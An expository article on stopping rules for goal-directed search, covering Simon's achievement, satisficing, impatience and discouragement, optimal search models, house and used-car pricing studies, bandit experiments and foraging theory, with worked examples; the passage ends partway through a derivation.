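# How Goal-Directed Processes End: Achievement, Satisficing, Impatience and Discouragement

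## Simon's four ways for a goal process to end

A goal-directed process is an activity that aims at a result. Examples include a person looking for lost keys, an animal hunting and a computer program searching for a proof. Each needs a stopping rule, a condition under which it ends. Reaching the goal is the obvious condition, but it cannot be the only one, because some goals are out of reach and others take more effort than they are worth. This matters most for a bounded agent, one with limited time, information and computing power, because working on one goal leaves it less time for others.

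In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon listed four stopping rules that cover a wide range of cases. The paper was a reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected, among other things, that computer models of thinking ignored the fact that people's thinking is never fully separate from their feelings and that almost everything they do serves several motives at once. Simon granted that most programs of the day had a single top-level goal, but he wanted to show that the same kind of system could handle many.

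Simon began by assuming that the human nervous system is a serial processor, a system that does only a few things at a time. He roughly estimated that its processes handle about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words, in a tenth of a second. Memorising one pair of nonsense syllables takes about 30 seconds, during which it can do little else. The same processor also has to meet the needs for food, water and sleep, and pursue everything else an adult wants. The simplest arrangement is a queue, in which a new need waits until the program for the current one has terminated. Simon noted that a queue works only if the needs together take up a small part of the available time, and if each need arises well before it becomes a matter of survival. The current program must also terminate, because otherwise the needs waiting behind it would never be met.

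### A walk to the 1400 block

Simon described the control of behaviour as a hierarchy of subroutines, small programs that larger programs call. In his example of walking down a street, a program for walking one block alternates left and right steps, checks whether the block has ended, and either terminates or repeats. A larger program, for walking to the 1400 block, runs the one-block program and then one for crossing an intersection, and repeats both until a check shows that the walker has arrived. An interpreter works down through the levels until it finds something it can execute immediately, such as a step with the left foot, keeping track of its place at each level.

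Each of these units is a goal process, a sub-process that works on one goal and then returns control to whatever started it. The stopping rule is the line in the program that tests whether the process should end.

In the walking program that line has a weakness. Someone who sets off in the wrong direction, or along a street that gives out at the 1200 block, never satisfies the test and never stops walking. There is one exit, and the world may not supply it. Simon's list of ways for a subroutine to end supplies more:

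- Achievement. The process ends because it has reached an all-or-nothing goal. Simon's examples are a proof of a theorem and a chess move that leads to checkmate.
- Satisficing. The process ends at the first result that is good enough, without looking for the best. Simon's examples are a course of action that yields at least k dollars of profit and a chess move that wins at least a pawn. The threshold at which a result counts as good enough is the aspiration level.
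- Impatience. The process ends because it has used up a set amount of time or effort, perhaps keeping whichever option is "best so far".
- Discouragement. The process ends because it has tried a set of methods and all of them have failed.

The rules can be combined freely, and Simon pointed out that chess programs already contained such mechanisms. For example, a program could look for a mate, settle for winning a pawn, and after three minutes play the best move it has found.

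*Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) traces satisficing to a paper that Simon published in 1955. Satisficing is closer to achievement than the examples suggest. Profit comes in degrees, but a plan either meets the target of "at least k dollars" or it doesn't. Once the agent has fixed k, a satisficing process therefore runs exactly like an achievement process, with a yes-or-no test at the end of every round. Simon classed the search for a proof as achievement, but *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (Geiger and Barnett, 1991) used it as an example of satisficing, because a theorem prover may accept a proof that is not the shortest. Both classifications are defensible, since a proof is either valid or invalid but can be longer or shorter.

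The remaining difference is that somebody chose k. An agent can lower its aspiration level when results are disappointing, but it can't make half a proof count as a proof. A satisficing agent also knowingly leaves better results unexamined, which is a loss if it has set the level too low.

### Interruption, and goals that are only suspended

A queue works well enough in a mild environment, but it fails when a need cannot wait. Simon therefore added a noticing process that runs alongside the current program, or in rapid alternation with it, and can interrupt it when something urgent turns up. The trigger may be a danger signal from outside (such as a sudden loud noise), a bodily reserve close to running out, or an anxious association from memory. Sudden, intense stimuli also rouse the autonomic nervous system and tend to come with felt emotion, and Simon concluded that much of what people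 call emotional behaviour comes from this interrupt system. He made exceptions, such as the intense feeling that music can produce.

Each of the four stopping rules depends on what the goal process has found, how long it has run, or what it has tried. Interruption does not belong among them because it depends on something outside the process, and it can occur when the process is one step from success as easily as when it is hopeless.

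Simon allowed that the system might abandon an interrupted program or resume it once the emergency was over. A suspended goal is therefore different from an ended one, though an outside observer could not tell them apart for a long while.

A computer can keep track of unfinished goals with a stack, which stores them in order and returns the newest first. Many psychological theories assumed that people have a stack too. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that this was a convenient simplification that became doctrine. In their model, a goal is an ordinary memory. Old goals fade slowly and interfere with new ones, and a person can retrieve a suspended goal only with help from a cue that was present when she set it aside and is present again when she needs it. They tested the model by simulating the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires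 the solver to repeatedly suspend one goal for another. If they are right, human goals can also end without any stopping rule, when a person intends to return to a goal but never encounters the cue she needs to retrieve it.

### When going on is worth it

Simon presented his rules as mechanisms. He did not argue for when to use each one, or for how to set k and the time limit. Two quantities make it possible to do so.

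Opportunity cost is the value that the time spent on this goal would have produced elsewhere. For a serial processor, it is above zero whenever something else worthwhile is waiting. The success rate over time, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance of succeeding in the next moment, given no success so far. Multiplying this rate by the worth of the goal gives the expected gain from one more moment of work. In general, the process should continue only while that gain exceeds the opportunity cost of the moment.

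Achievement fits this scheme easily, since further work on a finished proof gains nothing. A good aspiration level is one above which more searching would probably not improve the result enough to be worth the effort. A time limit makes sense when the success rate drops over time or other goals become more pressing. Discouragement requires a calculation, because each failure changes how likely the agent should think success is.

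Suppose a problem has a one-half chance of being solvable. If it is solvable, each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts; if it isn't, every attempt fails. The prize is worth as much as the effort of 20 attempts would earn elsewhere.

At the outset the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. Its expected gain is 20 × 1/10, or 2 attempts' worth, against a cost of 1, so the agent should try. Say it fails. The agent was going to see a failure on a solvable problem with probability 1/2 × 4/5 = 0.4, and a failure on an unsolvable one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the probability that the problem is solvable is now 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 0.444. After n failures it is

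0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1).

| Failures so far | Belief that the problem is solvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected gain from it, in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.089 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.078 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.339 | 0.068 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 0.058 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.247 | 0.049 | 0.99 |

An attempt breaks even when the belief is one in four. After four failures the belief is still above that, and after a fifth it is just below, so the agent should stop after the fifth failure.

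An agent that stops after five failed attempts gives up on about a third of the problems it could have solved, since all five attempts fail on a solvable problem with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Even so, no other limit does better on average. After subtracting the attempts used, a limit of five yields a net gain worth about 2.54 attempts per problem, compared with 2.43 for a limit of four, 2.53 for six and 1.69 for ten, so being off by one makes little difference. Never giving up would be far worse, because the agent would keep working forever on the half of all problems that can't be solved.

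The calculation depends on doubt about whether a solution exists. An agent certain that the problem was solvable would expect 4 attempts' worth from every further try, so no run of failures would justify stopping. An agent that began 90% sure would keep trying through fifteen failures.

In the example, the agent can work out the number five before it starts. It could just as well set a timer for the length of five attempts, and discouragement and impatience would then stop it at the same moment. The two rules can stop it at different times when attempts differ in length, or when a failed attempt reveals more than the fact that it failed. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) contains a case of the second kind. A gambler chooses repeatedly between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky machine that, on average, wins 1 per pull if it is good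 and loses 1 if it is bad. Each payout raises or lowers the gambler's belief that the machine is good. The best policy is to pull while that belief exceeds a cut-off, and then to switch permanently to the safe option. A gambler who considered only the next pull would quit once the belief fell below one half. The best policy can continue somewhat below that, at an expected loss on each pull, because a few good payouts may raise the belief again. The "expected gain" in the general test therefore has to include the value of what the agent might learn.

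### Ross's hidden object

The operations researcher Sheldon Ross treated the question more generally in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (1968), which considers an object hidden in one of several boxes. For each box, the searcher knows the probability p that the object is there, the cost c of one search, and the chance α that a search finds the object if it is there. Finding the object earns a reward R, and the searcher may quit at any time. The 1969 journal article of the same title gives the main result. It shows that if the reward is the same in every box, the best strategy either searches a box with the highest value of αp/c or stops. This rule settles which box to search next, so the searcher only has to decide whether to search or stop.

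Ross proved a condition for that decision that matches the general test. An optimal strategy never stops while any box has αpR greater than c, that is, while the chance of success on the next search, times the reward, exceeds the cost.

The worked example is a case of Ross's problem with two boxes. One has p = 1/2, α = 1/5, c = 1 and R = 20. The other stands for "there is no solution", and searching it never succeeds. Ross found this device in earlier work by Chew, in which there was some probability that the object was nowhere the searcher could find it. Each failed search makes it less likely that the object is in the first box and more likely that there is no solution. After the fifth failure, the expected reward from searching the first box again falls below the cost.

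Ross's condition says that an agent should continue while a single search is worth its cost, but continuing can also be right when no single search is. In Ross's example, box A holds the object with probability 0.4, and a search of A is sure to find it if it is there. Box B holds it with probability 0.6, and a search of B finds it 65% of the time if it is there. Every search costs 50 and the reward is 100. One search of A returns 40 on average and one search of B returns 39, both less than the cost. A plan of two searches still has a small expected loss, but a plan of three, A and then B twice, has an expected gain of about 2. This is because finding A empty proves that the object is in B, and each search of B then costs 50 and returns 65 on average. An agent that looks only one or two steps ahead would therefore give up too soon. That cannot happen in the example of the five attempts, where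 a failure always makes the next attempt less worthwhile.

Simon worked on this kind of problem himself a few years later. In *Optimal Detection Search* (1975), Kadane and Simon put two problems in one mathematical class: finding a single hidden object, and searching a set of sites that may each independently hold a treasure. In both, the task is to find the cheapest order for trying the sites. The strategies they compare include every site, so an unsuccessful search ends when the list runs out. This is discouragement as Simon defined it in 1967, with the set of methods fixed beforehand. Ross's searcher also has to decide how much of the list is worth trying.

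### Failures that raise the odds

How much a failure should discourage an agent depends on how its methods are related. Suppose there is a lock and ten keys, with a one-half chance that exactly one key fits and a one-half chance that none does. The prize is again worth 20 attempts. The first key has a 1 in 20 chance of fitting, so trying it just breaks even. After nine failures, the chance that any key fits has dropped from one half to 1 in 11. But only the last key remains, so its chance of fitting is also 1 in 11, nearly twice what the first key's was. With each failure, the agent becomes less confident that any key fits but more willing to try the next one, so it should try all ten and then stop.

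Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, describe an extreme case of this pattern. They note that in standard models of innovation, failures make the searcher more pessimistic until she stops after a finite time. In their model, she has an unlimited range of projects, of which at most one can succeed. She tries cheaper projects first, and the cost rises without bound. Each failure makes every untried project more likely to succeed. They prove that if such a search is worth starting, it is never optimal to end it without success, so it goes on for ever if the innovation is impossible, although the searcher does less and less in each period.

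McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler suggested in 2018 that researchers set an "alarm clock" on their projects, which is an impatience rule. Benkert and Letina direct their result against this advice, warning that an outsider who enforces the alarm may stop a search that its failures have made worth continuing. The warning is sound but limited, because their proof requires a searcher who can reduce her effort towards zero while keeping the project open takes no fixed amount of time or resources. Any such fixed demand would probably end the search, and a serial processor with other goals waiting usually faces one.

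Discouragement can also be temporary. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models an agent that pays a fixed cost to think up a new approach to a problem and then puts effort into it. Each approach is either valid or flawed. If ν is the initial probability that an approach is valid, and λ is the rate at which a valid approach produces success, then after an amount of effort K without success the belief in the approach is

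νe^(−λK) / (νe^(−λK) + 1 − ν),

and the success rate is λ times that. This is the formula from the five attempts, in continuous time. When the agent knows how hard the problem is, it gives each approach the same fixed amount of effort, moves on, and never returns. An approach it has dropped has ended.

When the agent does not know how hard the problem is, it returns to an approach it had stopped working on. In one of Wu's numerical examples, it works on a first approach until time 1.06 and on a second until 2.12, then divides its effort between them until 2.25. The failure of the second approach is a sign that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem the earlier failure of the first approach is weaker evidence against it. The prospects of a brand-new approach have therefore fallen further than those of the first, and a new approach takes resources to invent. The success rate on the first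 approach has still not gone up, because success comes slowly on a hard problem whichever approach the agent takes. The agent had only suspended the first approach, though it could not have known this when it stopped.

Wu's agent also never gives up on the problem as a whole. If the hard version has a solution, the agent keeps inventing approaches until one works. If the hard version is impossible, it stops inventing approaches after a finite number but keeps working on the ones it has, because the model doesn't penalize effort and the agent has no better use for it.

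## Selling a house or a used car: stopping at a good enough price

Simon's 1967 list left open where an aspiration level comes from, but he had already worked on the question in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). There he set out to replace the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity, and he wanted a model of a chooser with the information and computing power that people actually have. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit the article with the first formal model of this kind, although Simon did not use the phrase "bounded rationality" in his work until 1957.

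His main simplification was to let a payoff take only two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In his example, someone selling a house regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. A psychologist would call this threshold the seller's aspiration level, while an economist would call it her opportunity cost, the price at which she is indifferent between selling and keeping the house.

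With payoffs this simple, the chooser can first identify the outcomes that would satisfy her and then look for an option that leads only to those. She examines options one at a time and takes the first that passes. If she cares about several things that have no common measure, such as the salary and climate of a new job, she can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary she would give up for a better climate. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game chess positions. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

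Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both prices are satisfactory. He gave two answers. Offers for a house often arrive one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before she sees the next, in which case she never gets to choose between the two. And if extra money matters little to her beyond a certain point, the two-valued payoff approximates her preferences fairly well.

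### Lowering the level or widening the search

A seller who receives only low offers can lower her aspiration level or look for buyers she had not considered, perhaps by advertising in another town. Simon allowed for both. He suggested, as a "vague principle", that the aspiration level rises when a person easily finds satisfactory options and falls when she struggles to find them. The set of options considered can also change, narrowing when the search goes well and broadening when it goes badly.

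He had some informal evidence for the second response. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he had given them, and tried to invent safer ones.

According to Simon, the more persistent an organism is, the more it adjusts the set of options rather than the level. If the level keeps falling, it will sooner or later meet an offer, so lowering it tends to guarantee that the search ends. Widening the set preserves the original goal but doesn't guarantee an end to the search, because the new options may be no better than the old ones.

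Simon agreed that one could calculate exactly how persistent an organism should be if payoffs and the costs of finding new options were both measurable in money. But his central argument was that the organism generally does not know those costs.

### The right price for today

Simon (1953), a draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* for the RAND Corporation, left the question of how to set an aspiration level rationally to a promised later paper. He answered it for the house seller in an appendix to the published article. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price. She takes the highest offer above it or, if there is none, keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Simon showed that the best acceptance price for today equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell today, assuming that she sets every later acceptance price optimally. An offer above that figure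 is worth more to her than waiting, and a lower one is worth less.

The rule defines today's price by tomorrow's, so the seller needs a last day to start from. Suppose she receives one offer a day for four days, every price between 100,000 and 200,000 is equally likely, and she will accept anything on day four. If the house is still unsold that morning, she can expect the average offer, 150,000. That is therefore her acceptance price for day three. On day three there is a one-half chance of an offer above 150,000, and such offers average 175,000. Otherwise she goes on to day four. The expected sale price as day three begins is

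1/2 × 175,000 + 1/2 × 150,000 = 162,500,

which is her acceptance price for day two. The same step, repeated, gives the first day's price.

| Day | Acceptance price | Chance that the day's offer reaches it | Expected sale price if the house is unsold that morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169,531 | 30.5% | 174,173 |
| 2 | 162,500 | 37.5% | 169,531 |
| 3 | 150,000 | 50% | 162,500 |
| 4 | any offer | 100% | 150,000 |

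The acceptance price falls from day to day because the seller has fewer chances left, not because low offers disappoint her. She knows the range of offers from the start, so she learns nothing about day two from a low offer on day one. In Simon's psychological principle, the level falls because the searcher learns from failure that good offers are scarce. Someone watching the seller could not easily tell which of these reasons made her lower her price.

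Her minimum price does not need to be exact. If she kept the same minimum for the first three days, the best choice would be about 163,000, which would bring in 173,600 on average, only about 550 less than the best plan. Any fixed minimum between 150,000 and 180,000 comes within 5,000 of that plan. Outside that range she loses more. Holding out for 195,000 brings in about 156,800 on average, and holding out for 200,000 brings in 150,000, the same average as taking the first offer.

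### Is satisficing only optimal search?

The appendix opens Simon's theory to a stronger objection. If a fully rational seller does best by setting a price and taking the first offer above it, then satisficing may just be optimization that takes the cost of searching into account.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the classic account of such a searcher, whom Weitzman calls Pandora. She faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. For each box, she knows the cost of opening it and the probabilities of the possible rewards. She can open boxes in any order, stop whenever she likes and keep the best reward she has found. Weitzman proved that she needs only one number for each box, its reservation price. Leaving aside delays, this is the value z at which the cost of opening the box equals the expected amount by which its reward will exceed z, where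 that amount is zero if the reward is below z. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, then continue in descending order until her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

When the boxes are all alike, they share one reservation price, and Pandora stops at the first reward above it. Take the same range of house offers, but let the supply of buyers be unlimited and let each further offer cost the seller 2,000 in advertising and upkeep. The condition for z is then

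(200,000 − z)² / 200,000 = 2,000,

so z is 180,000. If an offer costs only 500, z rises to 190,000. A seller who takes the first offer of at least 180,000 fits Simon's description of a satisficer, and she is also doing as well as anyone could.

When boxes differ, the best one to open first can be one that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, which gives an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for the other order. The reservation prices, adjusted for delay, are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha.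 Omega's likely failure matters little because the department can still develop alpha afterward, while a success would end the search early.

Simon had in effect answered this objection in 1955, twenty-four years before Weitzman's article. A seller who has an acceptance price needs to know only whether today's offer exceeds it, but to calculate that price she needs "virtually complete information as to the probability distribution of offers" for every later period. A seller without that information makes do with what Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality". She assumes there is some price at which she is sure to sell by a given date, sets her acceptance price quite high at first, and adjusts it up or down as she sees the offers, until she accepts one.

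How much this matters depends on how wrong the seller's information is. Suppose the seller in the four-day example expects offers between 100,000 and 200,000, but buyers offer between 80,000 and 160,000. No offer can reach her first two acceptance prices, only one in eight reaches the third, and she sells for 124,400 on average. With the right information she would have averaged 139,300. Another seller makes no calculation and simply starts with an acceptance price of 150,000, lowers it by 15,000 a day, and takes any offer on day four. She averages about 137,900 in this weak market, about 13,500 more than the first seller. In the stronger market she averages 169,600, about 4,600 less than she would with the full calculation. A rule of thumb can also be wrong. If she had started at 190,000 and come down by the same steps, she would have refused every offer in the weak market until the last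 day.

Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize". The omissions he lists include learning about related probabilities, being unable to return to an earlier offer, and facing a binding deadline. The last two apply to the seller in the four-day example, and the first applies to anyone still finding out what her house is worth.

Economists have since tried to drop the assumption that the searcher knows the probabilities. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) studies a Pandora who does not know them and who tries to minimize the largest regret she could expect to feel afterwards. In the simplest version, each box holds either a fixed prize or nothing. If she assumes the boxes are independent, she becomes less likely to open any of them as their number grows, and with very many boxes she almost never starts. If she allows that the contents may be related in any way,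 her worst case is a single prize hidden among many empty boxes, and beyond a certain number of boxes she refuses to search. Adding boxes would never deter Weitzman's Pandora. The best stopping rule therefore depends on what the searcher knows and what she is trying to avoid, so there is no single "optimal search" rule that a satisficer might in fact be following.

The objection therefore holds for a searcher who knows the odds, but it weakens the less the searcher knows about them. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) similarly conclude that satisficing is typically inferior to optimization when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not.

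### Used-car dealers

Used cars are a useful case for studying how people set levels in practice, because a dealer can seldom be sure what a particular car will sell for. In *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer followed two models, the BMW 320 and the more expensive BMW 730, on the German website Autoscout for 15 months from December 2010. They counted cars as matching if they agreed on 27 attributes, with mileage rounded to the nearest 10,000 km. Even on so large a site, a car with any match typically belonged to a group of only three on a given day, which would give a dealer very little data for estimating demand. The main analysis covers 16,356 cars from 628 dealers, with each car tracked from its first posting to its last.

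Only about 12% of dealers started at or near the lowest price among matching cars, and the average starting price was a little under halfway up the range. Most dealers later cut the price. The average wait was 33 days and the average cut 3.4%, and 97% of all price changes were reductions. About half the dealers (51%) held each price for the same length of time, 24 days on average. Another 27% held the first price longest, for 47 days, then the second for 40 and the third for 37. The 19% who never changed the price tended to start lower.

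If a dealer holds each price for a fixed time and then cuts it, a car that has been on the lot for two months will be cheaper than an identical one that came in last week. Artinger and Gigerenzer call this the "cheap twin paradox". One of the researchers had noticed two practically identical cars at the same dealership, one more than 10% cheaper than the other. For 14% of the cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day. That would be hard to explain if dealers worked out the best current price for each type of car.

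The interviews support this. Artinger and Gigerenzer invited dealers in the more competitive areas to take part, and 55 agreed. Of these, 88% said they reconsider a price after a fixed interval. Most of them then look at new information before deciding on the change, but about a quarter of all 55 dealers set both the interval and the size of the cut in advance. The dealers also rated the importance of nine explanations for unchanging prices on a scale from 1 to 4. Holding a price until there is enough evidence that it is too high averaged 2.9. Only the appeal of certain price endings, such as a final 9, averaged higher, at 3.0, and none of the other explanations averaged more than 2.

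In Simon's terms, the dealer is satisficing when he sells to the first customer who will pay the asking price. His rule for lowering that price looks more like impatience, because it depends on how much time has passed. But time may well stand in for the number of customers who saw the advertisement and did not come, which the dealer cannot count. Where more customers see the advertisement each week, he should need less time to conclude that the price is too high. Consistent with this, holding times were about 3% shorter for each additional competing dealer in the region and for each additional 100 inhabitants per square kilometre. These effects are modest, and all the local and dealership characteristics together explain only about 8% of the variation in holding times.

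It is harder to say whether the habit pays. Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate an average profit of 18% per car, against 7% if the dealers had drawn prices at random in the way a standard economic model of such markets prescribes. These estimates assume, among other things, that each car sold at its last advertised price and that the highest last price in a group of matching cars was the most any customer would pay. They also compare the dealers' habit with only one other strategy, so some other way of adjusting prices might have earned more.

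### Choosing among sums

Laboratory experiments can observe more closely when a person stops searching. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that a person's final choice reveals little about this, because someone who picks a worse option may prefer it or may have stopped looking before she reached the better one. They propose recording how her provisional choice changes as she thinks. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, predicts two patterns if an experimenter can see the whole search. A satisficer who stops before the end of the list should choose the last option she looked at, and the value of the best option she has seen should predict whether she continues.

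Caplin, Dean and Martin ran an experiment of this kind in 2011. Each option was a sum of money written as a string of additions and subtractions, so finding its value took effort. The screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven operations in each. The method, which Caplin and Dean developed, rewards subjects for their choices along the way as well as their last one, so they have a reason to switch whenever they find something better. Subjects regularly missed the best option. Most of them worked through the options in sequence and stopped once they found one above a certain value. The estimates of that value, in dollars, were as follows.

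| Options on the screen | Three operations each | Seven operations each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 | 6.36 |
| 20 | 11.18 | 9.95 |
| 40 | 15.54 | 10.84 |

The figures show that subjects adjusted their aspiration levels to their circumstances, but not always as the theory of optimal search predicts. They accepted less when each option took more work to evaluate, which fits Weitzman's formula, since a higher cost of opening a box lowers its reservation price. But they also held out for more when the list was longer, which the formula does not explain, because a box's reservation price does not depend on how many other boxes there are. People may judge what is good enough by what they imagine the best option to be, and the best option in a list of 40 is probably better than the best in a list of 10.

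People may also not follow a pure satisficing rule when time is short. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure from sets of different sizes. People chose well among the items they had looked at, and their stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

### Levels that nothing can reach

A deadline limits the damage from an aspiration level that is too high. The seller who held out for 200,000 still sold on day four. If she had no deadline and never lowered her aspiration level, she would keep refusing offers forever.

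Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, show what happens to a simulated agent in a similar position. The agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose payout rates it does not know, a standard problem that researchers call a multi-armed bandit. It looks for a machine whose average payout reaches a given level. To each machine it assigns the value

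(share of past pulls spent on the machine) × (average payout so far − level),

and it pulls the machine with the highest value. If a machine pays above the level, the second factor is positive, and each pull tends to strengthen the agent's preference for that machine, so it settles there. If every machine pays below the level, all the values are negative. The least negative value then tends to belong to a machine that the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps going back to the ones it has neglected.

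Suppose one machine pays out 80% of the time and another 50%. With a level of 0.65, the agent soon settles on the better one. With a level of 1.0, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.5, and the two values balance only when the agent gives five pulls in seven to the better machine and two in seven to the worse. The agent keeps dividing its pulls this way indefinitely, however much evidence it collects that the second machine is worse. A level of 0.85 is also more than either machine can deliver, but the worse machine then gets only one pull in eight. The further the level lies above the better machine's payout rate, the more pulls the agent gives to the worse machine and the fewer payouts it gets.

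In their main experiment, Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines whose payout rates were drawn at random. They measured regret, the total the agent loses by not always pulling the best machine. Regret was low when the level was midway between the payout rates of the best and second-best machines. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi had already proved that regret stays finite at such a fixed level. With the level at 1.0, exploration did not settle, and regret kept growing linearly.

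The midway level has the same drawback as the house seller's calculated price, because setting it requires already knowing how good the two best machines are, which is what the agent is trying to find out. Shinriki and colleagues therefore tested a version that adjusts its own level. It compares the machine with the best record so far against each of the others. As evidence grows that the others are worse, it lowers the level towards the leading machine's average, until that machine counts as good enough. It recalculates from the original level every time, so the level can rise again if the evidence changes. This version had much less regret than the one whose level stayed at 1.0. However, Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that the adjustment is the best possible, and they tested it only on machines whose payout rates never change.

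## An animal leaving a patch of food: which stopping rule suits which environment

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon also described a simple organism that needs only enough food to survive. It lives on a mostly bare surface with a few scattered heaps of food. It can see a short way ahead, and a meal keeps it going for a limited number of moves. It wanders at random until it sees a heap, goes there, eats, and rests until it needs food again. This is satisficing, with an aspiration level set by the organism's bodily needs.

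The risk of living this way depends on the surroundings. Suppose one place in 10,000 holds food and each move brings 1,000 new places into view. A move then reveals no food with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. If the organism must see food within 100 moves to survive, it starves with probability 0.905¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 22,000. If it must see food within 50, the risk is about 1 in 150. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about bounded rationality. In a rich enough environment, the organism does not need to work out the best place to feed.

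Ecologists who began studying foraging in the 1960s usually modeled an animal as maximizing its average food intake over the long run. If animals that eat more also survive better or raise more young, there may be no fixed amount that counts as enough.

### The marginal value theorem

Food often comes in patches, such as a bush with berries or a tree with insects under its bark. A patch yields less as an animal empties it, but moving to another takes time. In 1976 the American ecologist Eric Charnov published a rule for when to leave, which he called the marginal value theorem.

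Let g(t) be the food an animal has gained after t minutes in a patch, and let τ be the travel time to the next one. If all patches are alike, its long-run rate of intake is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ).

Another minute in the patch raises this average if it brings in more than the average, and lowers it if it brings in less. The best moment to leave is therefore when

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ),

where g′(t) is the rate at which the patch is yielding food at that moment. In words, the animal should leave when the patch's rate of return has fallen to the average for the whole habitat, travel included. That average is the opportunity cost of a minute in the patch.

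Suppose a patch starts with 10 prey, the animal finds them at a rate of 10% of those remaining per minute, and travel takes five minutes. The number of prey found after t minutes in the patch is then g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−0.1t)), which gives the following results.

| Minutes in each patch | Prey caught per patch | Catch rate on leaving, per minute | Long-run rate, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
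| 8.6 | 5.8 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 7.8 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The best stay is 8.6 minutes, where the last two columns are equal. The animal then leaves more than four prey behind. If travel took 20 minutes, the long-run rate would fall to 0.22 and the best stay would rise to 15 minutes.

When patches differ in quality, the animal should leave each one when its rate of return falls to the same level, so it stays longer in the better ones. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (Scholey, Apps and Humphries, 2026) reanalysed data from a computer game in which people collect milk from fields. Each field's yield decays exponentially at a rate of 0.075 per second, from a starting value of 32.5, 45 or 57.5. For a starting yield r₀ and a habitat average ρ, the theorem gives a best leaving time of ln(r₀/ρ)/0.075. A player should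 therefore stay ln(57.5/32.5)/0.075, or 7.6 seconds, longer in the richest field than in the poorest, whatever the habitat average is.

### Three rules of thumb

The milk in that game flows continuously, but a bird catches insects one at a time. Its rate of return is zero between catches, so it cannot watch the rate fall smoothly to the average. Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, objects that the theorem therefore doesn't give a forager a rule it can use to decide when to leave. Ecologists have proposed three simple rules that an animal could follow:

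- The fixed-number rule: leave after catching a set number of prey.
- The fixed-time rule: leave after a set time in the patch.
- The giving-up-time rule: leave after a set time without a catch.

Searching one patch is a goal process within foraging, and these rules correspond roughly to satisficing, impatience and discouragement. The fixed-time rule matches most closely, since the animal leaves when its time is up and keeps what it has caught.

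The fixed-number rule resembles satisficing because a count of prey serves as the aspiration level. But Simon's organism stops because it has eaten enough, whereas a bird that leaves after its sixth insect may still be hungry and fly straight to the next tree. Leaving after six is a good choice only if the seventh insect would take longer to find than an insect elsewhere.

The giving-up-time rule is the loosest match, because it only partly resembles discouragement. Discouragement in Simon's sense follows the failure of a whole set of methods, but this animal has only one method, which it keeps repeating. It also counts only the time since its last catch, so it can become "discouraged" in the patch where it has fed best all day.

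### How the food is spread

Iwasa, Higashi and Yamamura showed in 1981 that any of the three rules can be the best, depending on how prey are distributed among patches. They assumed that the patches look alike and that the animal searches each one at random, so every remaining prey item has the same chance of being found in the next moment. If a is the search rate, an item is still undiscovered after time t with probability e^(−at).

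Take the randomly stocked habitat first. If prey settle independently of one another, the number in a patch follows a Poisson distribution, which means that a patch starts with n prey with probability e^(−m)mⁿ/n!, where m is the mean. Suppose the animal has found x prey by time t. The probability that the patch started with x + r prey, and that the animal has found exactly x of them, is

[e^(−m) m^(x+r) / (x+r)!] × [(x+r)! / (x! r!)] × (1 − e^(−at))^x × (e^(−at))^r.

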